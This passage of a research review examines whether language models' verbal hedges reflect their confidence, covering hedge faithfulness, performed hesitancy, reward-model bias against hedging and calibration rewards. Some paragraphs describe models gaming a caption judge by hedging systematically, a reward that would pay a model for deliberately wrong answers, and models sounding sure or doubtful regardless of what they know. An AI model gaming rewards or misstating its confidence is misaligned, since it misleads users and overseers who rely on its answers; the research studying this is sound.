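| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The error was larger across datasets than within one for all 13 models, and for GPT-5 it more than doubled. The rankings looked fairly stable when unhedged sentences were included, but without them the agreement fell for every model except Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.3 70B. In Qwen3-32B it fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Much of the apparent stability therefore comes from the difference between hedging and not hedging.

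The MICs of single words in Qwen3-32B show where the errors come from. PopQA, which covers often obscure facts, and SciQ, which has science exam questions, are from the earlier experiments. SimpleQA has hard factual questions, and HaluEval has questions about whether a given response contains a hallucination.

| Hedge | SimpleQA | PopQA | HaluEval | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
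| likely | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

On SimpleQA and SciQ, replacing "probably" with "possibly" changes the value by about 0.1, but moving from one dataset to the other changes the value of either word by more than 0.35. A "possibly" about school science in SciQ has more agreement behind it than a "probably" about an obscure film in SimpleQA. Even a careful writer's hedges would drift somewhat, because if "probably" covered everything from 0.5 to 0.9, its average would be higher on easy questions. But that can't explain a value of 0.96, which is well outside any such range.

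A hedge's MIC mostly follows how easy the dataset is. In 7 of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B, Liu and Cohan found a correlation of more than 0.6 between a given hedge's MIC on a dataset and the model's accuracy on that dataset.

The published values also suggest that the ranking of common hedges is more stable than 0.27 implies. The paper lists six hedges for Qwen3-32B (the four above, "presumably" and "apparently"), and "might" and "possibly" have the two lowest values on 10 of the 11 datasets. The 0.27 covers every hedge the model used often enough, so much of the instability may be among less common phrases. On HaluEval the values are also far apart, at 0.67 for "probably" and 0.24 for "possibly". The model does seem to distinguish strong hedges from weak ones, but the difference is small on most datasets, and the values for all the hedges shift together with the subject.

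Larger models in a family generally had smaller errors, but often also had a smaller spread among their hedges. Prompting didn't help. Telling Llama 3.1 8B that it was an agent with excellent awareness of its own confidence reduced the spread from 0.29 to 0.13.

The hedges do no better when judged by how people read them. In a survey that Liu and Cohan cite, people gave "probably" and "likely" a median probability of 70 per cent. Qwen3-32B's "probably" is therefore somewhat too confident on SimpleQA and much too cautious on SciQ. The gap between the model's confidence and the human reading tended to be larger for hedges with a high MIC.

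### Problems with the measurement

The prompt told the models to convey their uncertainty by hedging, which probably explains some of the strange values. For example, Qwen3-32B answered "It is likely that the gas used in carbonated beverages is carbon dioxide" even though all of its samples agreed. Without the instruction, it might have left out "likely". The limit of one hedge per sentence seems less important, since the three models tested without it still averaged little more than one. But the limit does exclude combinations such as "I think it might be". The study also doesn't cover long answers or step-by-step reasoning.

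Some of the hedges don't express doubt about the claim. For example, one of GPT-5's sentences says that colder oceans are "often" more hostile to algae. The analysis counts "often" as a hedge, with a MIC of 0.89, but a model can be certain that something often happens. On the same dataset, GPT-5's unhedged sentences have a MIC of 0.74, lower than the 0.81 for "most likely".

The larger problem is that agreement among samples is only a stand-in for confidence. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models the same 100 trivia questions and compared each answer with three more samples. All three samples agreed with four of one model's nine wrong answers and two of the other's eight. Agreement predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790, compared with 0.956 and 0.937 for the confidence number each model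 stated with its answer. Three samples measure agreement much more coarsely than 20 do, and 17 errors are very few. Still, if a stated number can contain information that agreement doesn't capture, a hedge might too. A "probably" on an answer that the model always repeats would look unfaithful by Liu and Cohan's measure even if it reflected a real weakness in the model's evidence.

### Performed hesitancy

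A text can also sound doubtful without specifying what is in doubt. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, calls this performed hesitancy. It includes stock phrases about complexity, such as "deeply nuanced" and "admits no easy answers", and remarks such as "it depends on how one defines causation" when no definition follows. Bakhshi contrasts these with genuine markers, such as "probably", "might" and "judging by the biopsy results", which indicate how strong a claim is or what it is based on.

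The study compared 225 argumentative essays. Experts wrote 75, other people wrote 75, and the remaining 75 came from GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the human essays predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

| Markers per sentence | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performed | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Genuine | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |

The models used phrases that performed hesitancy at twice the human rate, or about 12 in a typical essay compared with about 5 in an expert's. They used slightly fewer genuine markers than the experts but more than the non-experts. They left the question open at the end of 24 per cent of their essays, while only 2.7 per cent of the experts did so. Bakhshi found no significant differences between the four models, but some contributed only about a dozen essays.

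The prompt told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty. Bakhshi thinks this reduced performed hesitancy, but it could just as well have increased it, because a model can follow the instruction just by adding a phrase like "no easy answers". A language model did the annotation, without a formal check against human annotators.

The study also didn't measure how confident the models were. It classifies hesitancy by its form, counting "probably" as genuine, so it can't show whether a model that wrote "probably" or "deeply nuanced" had any doubts. Liu and Cohan's results suggest that form is a poor guide, because Qwen3-32B attaches "probably" to science answers on which its samples almost always agree.

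### How readers act on hedges

Hedges are useful to a reader only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and hedges 20 of the 100 at random. A reader who rejects every hedged answer will, on average, avoid 4 errors and lose 16 correct answers. If the 20 hedges were all on the 20 wrong answers, the same reader would avoid every error and lose no correct answers. The unprompted hedges in *Wrong with Confidence* were much closer to the random case.

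Earlier experiments with people are consistent with this. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites one in which hedging made users less confident and less willing to accept answers but didn't make them more accurate. Better-placed warnings may not be enough either, because users who learn that an answer is doubtful still need a way to find a better one. In another study it cites, people's decisions didn't improve because they also struggled with the cases in which the AI's confidence was low.

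*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes a study in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" changed how much people trusted and relied on a model. The results depended heavily on how the model phrased its doubt.

Showing uncertainty in more detail can backfire. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) displayed a model's uncertainty for single tokens, relations within the answer, or the whole output. The token-level display made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting errors. With the relation-level display, people clicked fewer links, did fewer web searches and reported relying on the AI more. The experiment tested displays added to the text rather than hedges within it, but a well-placed "probably" could have a similar effect if readers took the absence of a hedge elsewhere as a sign that they needn't check.

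### How training discourages hedges

People's reactions to hedges also shape the models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty, and that this teaches models to sound sure.

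In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how five reward models, including the one then leading a standard benchmark, score hedged answers. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of right and wrong answers. A reward model that can tell right answers from wrong ones should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one. All five instead gave higher scores to plain wrong answers than to hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy in ranking a right answer above a wrong one also dropped by an average of 22.6 per cent when the right answer was hedged.

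The researchers then computed a difference-in-means direction $p$ between hedged and plain answers in each reward model and removed it from the activations:

$$h \leftarrow h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The correction reduced the bias against hedging in every reward model. The corrected scores were higher for plain answers on questions where the model could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and higher for hedged answers where it couldn't. The bias had obscured this useful difference. A chatbot trained with the corrected scores might hedge more appropriately, but testing that would require training one.

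*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of work on how models verbalise uncertainty, cites a study in which reward models gave negative scores to statements with weakening phrases. The reward models also scored statements with strengthening phrases lower than plain ones. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models favour high stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct.

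Reward models don't treat all imprecise language alike, however. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models were miscalibrated in more than half of cases involving vague wording, and traced such biases to the models' training data. If training penalises "I'm not sure" but not vague phrases, that could help explain why models so often use hesitant wording that doesn't reflect their confidence. Nobody appears to have tested this link.

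Other stages of training contribute too. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed two families of open models from the base model through fine-tuning on example answers and preference training, and in one family through a further stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. The probabilities for the first token of an answer became more concentrated at every stage. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one doesn't encourage expressing doubt, since "probably Bournemouth" and "Bournemouth" get the same score. It also favours guessing over declining to answer.

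In some settings, training encourages too many hedges. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains models to caption images and uses a judge to compare the claims in different captions. A model could game the judge by hedging systematically, so the method multiplies the reward by

$$e^{-0.1 \, \max(0,\; n - n_{\text{free}})}$$

where $n$ is the number of ambiguous expressions, among them "probably", "perhaps" and "might be", and $n_{\text{free}}$ is an allowance that grows with the length of the caption. One hedge over the limit costs about 10 per cent of the reward and five cost about 39 per cent. The penalty depends only on the count, so a justified "perhaps" costs as much as an evasive one.

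### Rewards for accurate confidence

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found that asking models to hedge gave limited and inconsistent improvements. In one test with Mistral 7B, this prompting raised a version of the calibration error from 0.239 to 0.251, while the paper's own method, which adjusts the wording to match a calibrated confidence score, lowered it to between 0.109 and 0.120.

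*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) changes the reward itself. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $a = 1$ for a correct answer and $a = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets it out, is

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

Suppose that the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct. The expected reward is then

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)\,q^2$$

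which is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. If a model is right 60 per cent of the time, it earns 0.36 on average by stating 0.6 and only 0.27 by stating 0.9. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also gains by finding better answers.

A logarithmic penalty can reward a model for deliberately answering wrongly. A model with an even chance of being right would earn an average of 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19 by giving its best answer and stating 50% confidence, but 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence. The squared penalty removes this incentive because the honest response earns an average of 0.25.

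*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula by averaging a reward over users who tolerate different levels of risk. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses ordinary fine-tuning with a squared penalty on the token that expresses the model's confidence.

These rewards have the correct optimum, but training doesn't necessarily reach it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that standard reinforcement learning of this kind improved the Brier score and the ECE but worsened AUROC, meaning that the models' stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well. The models tried few different confidence values per question, so training had few to compare. An extra round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning doubled the number of values and improved all three measures.

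Hedging words are harder to reward than numerical confidence, because someone has to decide how much confidence "probably" expresses. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists one solution in its survey of training signals, which is to have a surrogate reader interpret the text and base the reward on that interpretation. Another is to train the model to express its confidence as a number, then convert the number into words.

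Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models on 2,000 PopQA questions to give a confidence score for every sentence. The reward depended mainly on whether the score matched the agreement among sampled responses, and less on accuracy, calibration and format. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then rewrote the answer with hedges chosen to fit the scores.

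The method's new element concerns self-assessment. The model also predicts what share $F_{\text{pred}}$ of its scores are faithful, and the program compares this with the actual share $F$:

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F)^2$$

When a response is more faithful than the average for its question, the program multiplies that part of the training signal by $1 + Z$. The table gives faithfulness, averaged over ten datasets, where 1 is a perfect match:

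| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Prompt about self-awareness | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on hedged examples | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning, scores | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| With self-assessment, scores | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| With self-assessment, hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70 with the self-awareness prompt, so two small models overtook much larger ones. Without self-assessment, Qwen scored 0.75 on PopQA, the dataset it was trained on, but only 0.20 on HaluEval. With self-assessment, both small models scored at least 0.80 on every dataset.

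It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from self-assessment. If a model predicts 0.9 and the true share is 0.5, $Z$ is still 0.84, so the multiplier is 1.84 instead of 2. Most faithful responses therefore get nearly double weight however well the model judges itself, and comparing the method with plain reinforcement learning doesn't separate the effect of self-assessment from that of the extra weight. The final hedges also don't show that Llama or Qwen learned what "probably" means, because Gemini chose the words.

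### What models learn from predicting their own accuracy

Training a hedge to match accuracy assumes that the model can learn to recognise its errors. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated what models learn from such training. They trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine or arithmetic before answering. Accuracy here meant the probability the model would give to the correct option. They read each prediction from a linear probe trained jointly with light finetuning of the model.

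They compared the predictions with accuracy and with output consistency, which is high when the model concentrates its probability on one option. With $M$ options and entropy $H$, it is

$$\text{Con} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

Accuracy and consistency differ most when a model is confidently wrong. If it assigns a probability of 97 per cent to a wrong option and 1 per cent to each of the other three, including the correct one, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88.

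Before training, the percentages that the models stated had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 on held-out topics. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of training, because it also changes the measure of confidence from stated percentages to a probe.

On the held-out medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions followed consistency (a correlation of 0.94) more closely than accuracy (0.81). The model predicted high accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, its predictions followed accuracy (0.99) more closely than consistency (0.84). The held-out arithmetic problems were very similar to the training problems, whereas ophthalmology and physiology were new subjects.

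When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine questions, the models' predictions also followed consistency more closely than accuracy. The farther a question was from the nearest training questions, the more the prediction resembled consistency instead of accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). The predictions began to track consistency early in training. They began to track accuracy later, and only on questions close to the training questions.

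The researchers also repeated the training with the probe halfway through the network. Consistency tracking persisted, so the probe wasn't just reading the finished answer probabilities from the last layer. The advantage of accuracy over consistency on arithmetic almost disappeared.

These findings suggest that a model can detect how concentrated its beliefs are on any question, but must learn from examples how often those beliefs are right. Learning which kinds of arithmetic problems it gets wrong would then not help it much in judging its accuracy on questions about eye diseases.

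The word "probably" would presumably have the same limits even if a model were trained to use it. Suppose a developer uses medical questions with known answers to train a model to write "probably" when it has about a 70 per cent chance of being right. On similar questions, the word might indicate how often such answers are correct, but on a question about maritime law it would mostly reflect how far the model's possible answers agree. If the model had learned a common misconception about salvage rights, it would state the misconception without a hedge, despite the calibration training.

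This goes beyond what the experiment tested. The models chose from four to ten options without reasoning first, and a probe estimated their confidence. The training also left them unable to answer the questions, whereas a model that hedges has to produce the answer and the estimate together. A developer could check for the problem by collecting questions that are far from the training data and to which the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, then counting how many of those answers contain a hedge.
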